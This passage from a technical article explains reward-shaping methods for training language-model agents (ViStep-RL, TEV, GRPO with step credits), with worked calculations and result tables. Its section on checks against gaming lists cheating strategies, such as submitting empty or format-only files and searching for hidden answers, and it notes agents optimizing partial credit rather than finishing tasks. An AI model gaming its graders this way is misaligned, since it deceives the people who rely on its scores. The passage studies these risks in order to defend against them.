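That agent had no reward for a correct answer either. It learned only from the penalties for errors, which still produced much of the improvement. The model completed 8.0 per cent of the held-out tasks before reinforcement learning, 12.5 per cent after training with only the penalties, and 15.5 per cent after training with the full reward.

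The exact shape of the graph mattered little in these tests. Agents completed 25.8 per cent of the 500 tasks when trained with the correct graph, 24.6 per cent with randomly placed arrows between the subgoals, and 25.2 per cent with no prerequisites. All agents faced the same full checks in the final test, so the differences reflect only the graph's effect on learning.

### How errors in the potential add up

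Even a program that checks evidence can make mistakes, for example by rejecting a correct record because of its wording. Let the recorded potential at step t be Φₜ + ηₜ, where the error ηₜ is never larger than ε in either direction. If the reward is the change in potential, the error in the total is

(η₁ − η₀) + (η₂ − η₁) + … + (η_T − η_T₋₁) = η_T − η₀.

This is at most 2ε, because each of the two remaining terms is at most ε. If the reward is the current value, the error is

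η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T,

which can be as large as Tε. With ε = 0.05 and 30 steps, the limits are 0.1 and 1.5. An error of 1.5 is larger than the whole reward that ViStep-RL gives for a perfect attempt.

The difference is greatest for errors that persist. Suppose the program wrongly accepts one of the five subgoals in the price example for ten steps and then corrects itself. This makes the total of the current values 2.0 too high but doesn't affect the total of the changes. In ViStep-RL, the starting value is exactly zero because the agent hasn't done anything yet, so the error in the total of the changes is at most ε instead of 2ε.

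These limits don't cover penalties given for errors by mistake, which don't cancel and each lower the total by 1/N. The bound also applies only to the total, and the reward for a single step can be wrong by up to 2ε as well. With ε = 0.05, an action that achieves nothing could receive a reward of 0.1.

### What the training update uses

Errors in single steps matter in ViStep-RL because its training update doesn't credit an action with later rewards. The agent attempts each task eight times, and the program uses the total rewards of these attempts only to skip tasks where all eight are the same. For the remaining tasks, it calculates a weight for each action from that action's own reward. A positive weight makes the action more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

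The weight has two parts. The first is 0.25 for any reward of at least 0.05 and −0.25 for any reward of −0.05 or lower, and it varies linearly in between. The second compares the action with others at a similar stage of the same task. The program subtracts their average reward from the action's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It adds the result to the first part only if the result has the same sign as the reward, so an action with a negative reward never gets a positive weight. An ordinary comparison between rewards of −0.1 and −0.3 would give a positive weight to the action with −0.1.

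An agent that gets no credit for later rewards can't learn to delay in order to earn more of them, so the argument about long episodes doesn't directly explain the 3.2-point gap at 3 billion parameters. But under this update, rewarding the current value of Φ can also give positive weight to useless or harmful actions. In the price example, doing nothing at Φ = 0.8 earns a reward of 0.8, so its weight is at least 0.25. Even overwriting the record, which lowers Φ to 0.4, gets a positive weight unless the penalty for errors is large enough to prevent it. If the reward is the change in Φ, doing nothing has a weight of zero and overwriting the record has a negative weight.

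Rewards that cancel can still affect the update. Overwriting the record earns −0.4, and restoring it earns +0.4. Suppose no other action is comparable to the overwriting, so its weight is −0.25. Suppose also that the program compares the restoring with eight actions that each gained 0.2. The restoring is then 2.8 standard deviations above the mean of the nine actions and gets a weight of about 3.1.

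The 3-billion-parameter model also learns from only two actions per attempt, the two with the largest absolute weights. One of them is the action that restores the record. If the other six actions all have weights of 0.25 or −0.25, the program picks the second at random, and five times out of six it leaves out the action that overwrote the record. The model then learns to repair a record but not to avoid damaging one. No weight directly encourages the damage, but both actions write to the memory, so making the repair more likely could also affect how often the model overwrites records.

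Other training methods can distort step rewards far more. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes agents whose telescoping rewards could add up to no more than 0.1. Their training still collapsed because the update rescaled the rewards of single steps.

Crediting each action only with its own reward also misses delayed effects. Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model stored all three words correctly in the task with three photographs, but it couldn't find them again. The original model searched 11 times in a row for a label that none of its records had. After training on example episodes, it found only one of the three records and gave the wrong answer. A record with an unhelpful label earns the same reward as one with a good label, and the failure appears only later, when a search finds nothing.

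*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) shows that weighting an action by its immediate reward plus the change in a potential is unbiased only if the potential equals the expected return under the current policy. An accurate success potential would be lower after the agent stored a record it was unlikely to find again than after it stored one it was likely to find, but the share of verified subgoals is the same in both cases.

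Separate weights for each action worked better than one weight for the whole attempt. Chen and colleagues tested both with the 7-billion-parameter model, once with a reward for the final answer only and once with the graph reward. The table shows strict completion on 200 tasks.

| Reward | One weight per attempt | One weight per action |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| Graph | 54.0% | 60.0% |

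With one weight per attempt, it makes no difference which step earned a reward. The graph reward's 5.5-point advantage in that column must therefore come from the totals, which include credit for unfinished attempts and penalties for errors. With a reward for the final answer and one weight per action, only the answering action has any weight, yet this setup still did better than spreading the same reward over the whole attempt.

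## TEV: a training reward that keeps credit for unfinished work

Under ViStep-RL's reward, an almost complete attempt earns almost as much as a complete one. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, October 2026) instead gives a large reward for passing a strict test and a small one for progress still in place at the end. The paper uses this reward to train language-model agents on long software tasks that the models almost never complete before training. The progress reward can change which of two policies has the higher average reward, but Hu and colleagues accept this so that agents can learn from failed attempts.

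### Tasks built backward from the answer

In one of the tasks, the agent has to build a clean database from six months of messy retail data. A designer who starts with messy data must first work out the right answer. TEV's generators are programs that start with the answer:

1. The generator creates a complete, correct set of customers, products and transactions. It also decides which records it will damage later, and how.
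2. It divides the work into stages and records which stages depend on others.
3. It writes the correct data to ordinary input files and checks that it can recover the data exactly from them.
4. It damages the files as planned, for example by duplicating records or making category names inconsistent. The damage is reversible, so the files still determine the right answer.
5. It writes the instructions for the agent.

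The agent receives the instructions and the damaged files. The solution and the grading programs stay hidden.

In a finance task made the same way, the damage can mislead an agent but leaves the task solvable. A fictitious company has 246 million dollars in cash. Its original annual report gives 239 million, an amended report gives 243 million, and a structured data feed gives 246 million. Under a policy in the instructions, the data feed takes priority. An agent that trusts the amended report instead gets the wrong figure.

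Hu and colleagues made 1,170 tasks in seven fields, including data engineering, security and quantum computing. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash typically needed 12 minutes per attempt, compared with 2 minutes or less on five earlier collections of training tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, an untrained model with 27 billion parameters, passed 3.2 per cent of the tasks in single attempts.

### Scoring a workspace that isn't finished

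The state in TEV is the agent's workspace, meaning the files as they stand after a turn. A grading program compares them with the hidden solution part by part. For the retail database, the parts include the table structure, the customer and product tables, the transaction table, the links between tables and the summary figures. The potential is

Φ(s) = Σ wᵥ c̃ᵥ(s),

where wᵥ is the weight of part v and the weights add up to 1. The program first gives each part its own score between 0 and 1. The credited score c̃ᵥ is the lowest score among that part and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly.

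In a simplified version with four parts of equal weight, a workspace might look like this:

| Part | Depends on | Own score | Credited score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and product tables | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Transaction table | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Links between the tables | Both of the above | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Monthly totals | The links | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Φ is the average of the last column, 0.7. If the agent repairs the transaction table completely, the credited scores of the links and the totals rise to 0.9, and Φ rises to 0.95. If the agent instead overwrites the transaction table with worthless data, all three lower entries fall to 0 and Φ falls to 0.25.

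ViStep-RL's prerequisites work similarly, but each subgoal is either verified or not. TEV's rule gives partial credit but can still hide progress. For example, raising the links' score from 0.7 to 0.9 adds no credit while the transaction table's score stays at 0.6. Hu and colleagues graded attempts at the retail task after every turn, and the final potentials clustered at a few levels, such as 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90.

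### Checks against gaming the score

Before admitting a task, Hu and colleagues test it with 14 ways of cheating, including submitting empty files, copying the input, producing files with the right format but no real content, and looking for hidden answers. Each attempt must score exactly 0 on both the strict test and the potential.

Other checks examine the potential itself. It must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for partly correct work, rise to 1 along a reference solution and fall when the agent destroys something. It must equal 1 if and only if the strict test would accept the workspace. Rewriting a correct output without changing its meaning must not change the grade.

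The potential and the strict test also share no code with each other or with two separately written solvers. The two solvers must produce identical outputs. This separation keeps a programming error in one grader from spreading to the other. It offers less protection against a misunderstanding in the task's specification, which all four programs follow. An agent can try far more than 14 tricks during training, so passing these checks makes gaming less likely but doesn't rule it out.

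### GRPO learns nothing from a group of failures

GRPO reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

(Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

With only an outcome reward, every attempt in a group of failures gets a reward of 0. The group average is then also 0, so every advantage is 0. (Programs add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The group takes as much compute to generate as any other but has no effect on the policy.

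If the agent passes with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With G = 8, this happens in 66 per cent of groups when p = 0.05 and 92 per cent when p = 0.01. Larger groups are less likely to fail entirely, but they take more compute. Hu and colleagues train with 24 attempts per group, which would lower the two figures to 29 and 79 per cent.

These calculations assume that all tasks are equally hard. If an average pass rate of 5 per cent comes from a few easy tasks and many that the agent never completes, the share of failed groups is higher.

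Groups with one success also provide less information than they could. In a group of eight attempts, the successful one gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38, whether the agent nearly finished or never started.

The problem is common in other settings. In one experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), about 90 per cent of groups contained only failures at the start of training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance. This correlation doesn't establish how much the failed groups harm training, because a weaker model also fails more problems. Groups in which every attempt succeeds are equally uninformative. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends tracking the share of groups whose attempts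 all succeed or all fail, starting from the first training step.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several existing remedies. DAPO discards groups whose attempts all have the same outcome and samples new ones, MT-GRPO shifts training effort between tasks, and RL-ZVP bases credit on how uncertain the model was about each token. *TRCA* (2026) scores individual steps, which becomes the main way to distinguish attempts with the same outcome.

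A unanimous group can still be useful when the program trains on the same attempts several times, because some methods include a term that pulls the policy back towards the version that made the attempts. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO did much worse when the program ignored unanimous groups completely, apparently because it lost this stabilizing effect.

### One point for passing, a quarter for progress

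TEV's reward for a whole attempt is

R = (1 if the attempt passes) + 0.25 × Φ(final workspace).

Each turn, the agent receives a progress reward equal to 0.25 times the change in the potential Φ. The potential starts at 0 in the untouched workspace, so these rewards add up to 0.25 times its final value.

An attempt passes only if the agent submits its work and the strict test accepts it. In one group of eight attempts at the retail task, two agents submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of space for text, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. The outcome reward gives all eight attempts 0, but TEV's reward gives 0.25 to the attempt with the complete database and less to the others, so the attempts have different advantages.

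If four failed attempts end at potentials of 0.05, 0.26, 0.69 and 0.90, a progress weight of 0.25 gives them rewards of 0.0125, 0.065, 0.1725 and 0.225. GRPO's formula turns these into advantages of −1.26, −0.64, +0.64 and +1.26. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so a weight of 0.01 would give practically the same advantages. When every attempt in a group fails, training therefore optimizes only progress, even if its weight is small.

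The 1999 theorem requires the potential to be zero when an episode ends, as Müller and Kudenko also note. If TEV followed this rule, the rewards for every failed attempt would again add up to 0. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the final potential, and they state that their reward is not policy-invariant.

### When an agent that never passes earns more

A passing attempt always earns more (1.25) than a failed one (at most 0.25), but a policy that passes less often can still earn a higher average reward. A policy that passes 10 per cent of the time and otherwise ends at Φ = 0 averages 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125. A policy that always stops at Φ = 0.9 never passes, but it averages 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225.

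Hu and colleagues work out how far this can go. Let p be a policy's chance of passing and m the average final potential of its failures. Its expected reward is

1.25p + 0.25(1 − p)m.

The less successful policy gains the most from the progress term if its failures all end at m = 1 and those of the other policy at m = 0. Even then, with pass rates p₁ < p₂, it can earn more only if

p₂ − p₁ < 0.2(1 − p₁).

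A policy that passes at least 20 percentage points more often than another therefore always earns more reward. If the weaker policy passes half the time, a lead of 10 points is enough.

That is reassuring when an agent often succeeds, but less so at the start of training. If pass rates are around 3 per cent, a policy could increase its pass rate several times over and might still receive less reward than one that never passes. A smaller weight would reduce the lead needed to rule this out. With 0.05 instead of 0.25, a lead of 5 percentage points would always be enough.

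The weight also affects how much risk an agent should take. For the arm that can hold a peg at Φ = 0.8 or risk a final push, the push was worthwhile under an outcome reward plus a full-weight plain difference only if its chance of success was above 40 per cent. With TEV's weight, the threshold is 16 per cent (0.25 × 0.8 / 1.25). A software agent can often avoid the choice by copying its files before a risky change.

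In TEV, a failed submission keeps its progress credit, so an agent with no time left to finish its database loses nothing by submitting it unfinished. ViStep-RL, by contrast, penalizes wrong answers.

### Whether the trade is worth making

The argument for keeping the final potential is strongest on tasks where the agent would otherwise get no learning signal. Hu and colleagues graded 24 groups of eight attempts at versions of the retail task, half by the untrained 27-billion-parameter model and half by a trained one. None of the 192 attempts passed, so the outcome reward would have given the agent nothing to learn from, but the final potentials differed within every group. However, all 24 groups came from one kind of task, and the trained model also failed every time. The test therefore shows that the reward can differ between failed attempts, but not that learning from those differences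 leads to passes.

A designer could instead give the agent easier tasks until it sometimes succeeds. This keeps the outcome reward as the only objective, but it limits training to tasks the agent can already complete occasionally. Hu and colleagues prefer to leave the task unchanged and give more detailed feedback. However, they do train their smaller model on easier tasks, using 264 from the smallest size tier.

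The main objection is that when every attempt in a group fails, the agent is trained to make progress as the grading program defines it. If finishing requires a different approach from the one that collects the most partial credit, the agent learns the wrong approach from those groups. Giving each reward only once doesn't remove this risk, because, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out, even a one-time milestone bonus can change which attempts an agent should prefer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that agents have collapsed in training when an unsuitable progress reward became the whole objective in failed groups. They argue that their own reward is safe because it measures exact progress towards a known solution.

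They also argue that any harm would appear in their results, which include pass rates on strict tests. This check is sensible, but it can reveal only distortions large enough to be distinguished from chance variation.

### What the 9-billion-parameter comparison found

To test the reward, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the same tasks in four ways. They then gave each version five attempts at 18 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a separate benchmark whose own graders award scores between 0 and 1. They also report the computing time for one training step on 32 graphics processors (GPUs).

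| Training | Mean score | Mean of best scores in five attempts | Tasks fully solved at least once | GPU-hours per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Outcome reward only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Progress reward, pooled normalization | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 | 10.9 |
| Current value of Φ at every turn | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
| Full method | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

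Every version with a progress reward had a higher mean score than the one with only the outcome reward. The gain in complete solutions is much less certain. The full method solved one more task than the others, and its share of passing attempts was 7 per cent instead of 6, a difference of about one attempt in 90. Hu and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run could change the order.

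Steps take more computing time with outcome rewards because the training program discards groups with identical rewards and replaces them until it has eight useful ones. Outcome rewards produce many more groups that have to be discarded. Since the outcome-only version doesn't train on these groups, it is a stronger baseline than you would expect from the 66 per cent calculation. However, it still spends computing time generating them, and it learns only from tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Hu and colleagues report computing time per step but don't compare the versions at equal total computing time.

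Pooled normalization and the full method both credit a turn with the sum of the rewards from that turn onward. Pooled normalization compares this sum with the average for whole attempts, while the full method compares it with the sums at the same turn in the other attempts.

Suppose a group of attempts are identical, and Φ rises by 0.2 on each of four turns. The remaining rewards at those turns are 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The average for a whole attempt is 0.20, so pooled normalization gives the turns credits of 0, −0.05, −0.10 and −0.15. Later turns get negative credit only because less reward remains to be earned. The full method gives every turn a credit of 0, as it should when the attempts are identical.

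The version that uses the current value of Φ as the reward keeps rewarding progress already made, as in ViStep-RL's comparison. It also credits each turn only with its own reward, so the test changes two things at once. Hu and colleagues report that attempts with this version were longer and more often ran out of space before submitting. But its mean score was the same as the full method's, so the evidence for using changes in Φ here comes mainly from the best-of-five scores and the length of the attempts.

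Training the 27-billion-parameter model with the full method raised the number of tasks solved within five attempts from 3 to 5 out of 18. On 18 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the share of passing attempts rose from 4 to 10 per cent. Both comparisons are with the untrained model, so they measure the combined effect of the training tasks and the reward.

### Credits that add up to zero can still move the policy

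In a group of failures, progress rewards with a terminal potential of zero give every attempt the same total, but they can still affect training unless the program uses that total. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a text of two tokens.

The potential starts at 0, rises to 1 after the first token and returns to 0 after the second. The rewards are therefore +1 and −1, which add up to 0. For each token, there is a direction in which the model's parameters can change to make that token more likely. Call these directions s₁ and s₂. A training update multiplies each direction by the token's credit and adds the results. If each token's credit is its own reward, the update is

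(+1)s₁ + (−1)s₂ = s₁ − s₂.

The update s₁ − s₂ is zero only if the two directions are the same. It makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. A single credit c for the whole text gives c(s₁ + s₂), which can't equal s₁ − s₂ for any c if the directions are linearly independent.

For example, suppose the model chooses each token with probability 0.5, and each choice has its own parameter, the log of the odds, which starts at 0. Then s₁ is (0.5, 0) and s₂ is (0, 0.5). With a step size of 1, the update changes the parameters to 0.5 and −0.5, even though the total reward was zero. The probability of the first token rises to 0.62, and that of the second falls to 0.38.

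How it changes depends on the rule for assigning credit:

| Credit for each token | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward of the attempt | 0 | 0 |
| Own reward only | +1 | −1 |
| Own reward and all later ones | 0 | −1 |

The last rule also changes the policy after a single attempt. But if the potential always ends at 0, the second token gets −1 whichever token the model chooses, so the effect averages out over many attempts. When each token is credited only with its own reward, the effect doesn't average out, and training reinforces the first token even if its potential is too high. This happens although the rewards have exactly the form that the 1999 theorem requires.

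TEV uses the last rule and compares attempts at the same turn. If its final potential were zero, turns in a failed group could still receive different credits, but these would depend only on the progress made before each turn and, on average, would add only noise. Because TEV keeps the final potential, an action's credit depends on the progress that follows it.

The theorem is about which policies have the highest return, not how training should update a policy. *TACO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, rewards a difference in potential but applies GRPO's normalization to that reward. It therefore presents the theorem as support for the form of the reward, not as a guarantee for the whole training method.

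Singh and colleagues also observed the effect in training. They adjusted the step credits to add up to zero within every solution and combined them with GRPO's outcome credit. When the step credits had low weights, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems stayed within 3 points of its accuracy with outcome rewards alone. At a high weight, it ended 12.4 points lower. The step credits still pointed in nearly the same direction as a separate estimate of how to improve accuracy, so a wrong direction doesn't explain the drop. The model's choices became much more random, which suggests that training optimized an imperfect signal too strongly.

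A smaller test used problems so difficult that about 89 per cent of groups had identical outcomes. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points with outcome rewards alone and fell by 1.7 points with added step credits. Each method had only three runs, and one bad run accounts for much of the difference. Unlike TEV's credits, the test's credits added up to zero within each solution, so they couldn't favour one failed attempt as a whole over another. The test also estimated progress by letting the model continue from unfinished solutions, which provides little information when almost every continuation fails, whereas TEV compares the workspace with a known solution.

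### What step credits cost

In their main experiments, Singh and colleagues test whether step credits are worth the computing time they require. Using Monte Carlo estimation, they have the model continue each solution from five points and credit each step with the change in the share of correct continuations.

After the same number of updates, training with four continuations per cut scored 1.5 points higher than outcome-only GRPO. But the continuations made up 91 per cent of the generated text. When both methods were limited to the same amount of text, training completed 50 updates with the progress reward and 584 with the outcome reward. The table shows the difference in accuracy from outcome-only GRPO for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over 12 runs.

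| Continuations per cut | Equal amount of generated text | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

An earlier set of five runs with four continuations gave a similar deficit of 14.3 points for equal text. In another study, Singh and colleagues allowed longer solutions and gave four versions of the progress reward as much training time as outcome-only GRPO. All four scored lower than outcome-only GRPO, the closest two by 1.1 points.

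Another experiment replaced the continuations with a small model that predicts success from the language model's internal state. Rewarding changes in this prediction gave about the same accuracy as outcome-only GRPO for the same amount of text (0.4 points lower, within the margin of error). For the same training time, accuracy was 1.2 points lower, because fitting the predictor takes time.

Choosing better training problems helped two of the six models. Before each update, the program predicted the chance of success on 24 problems and trained mostly on those closest to 50 per cent, where unanimous groups are less common. With equal amounts of text, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another, but the other four had no significant gain on the same range of problems. Doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO was nearly as effective for the two models that gained.

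These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters that answer mathematics problems in a single turn, so they are not direct evidence of how agents will perform on long software tasks. TEV also differs greatly in how much compute its progress estimates need, since the language model generates no extra text to score a workspace. Grading a submitted workspace typically takes 0.3 seconds, and discarding fewer groups reduced the total compute per training step. Most of the additional effort goes into writing and checking the task generators beforehand. It remains untested whether that effort produces a better agent than spending the same resources on outcome rewards, easier tasks or a better learning rate.
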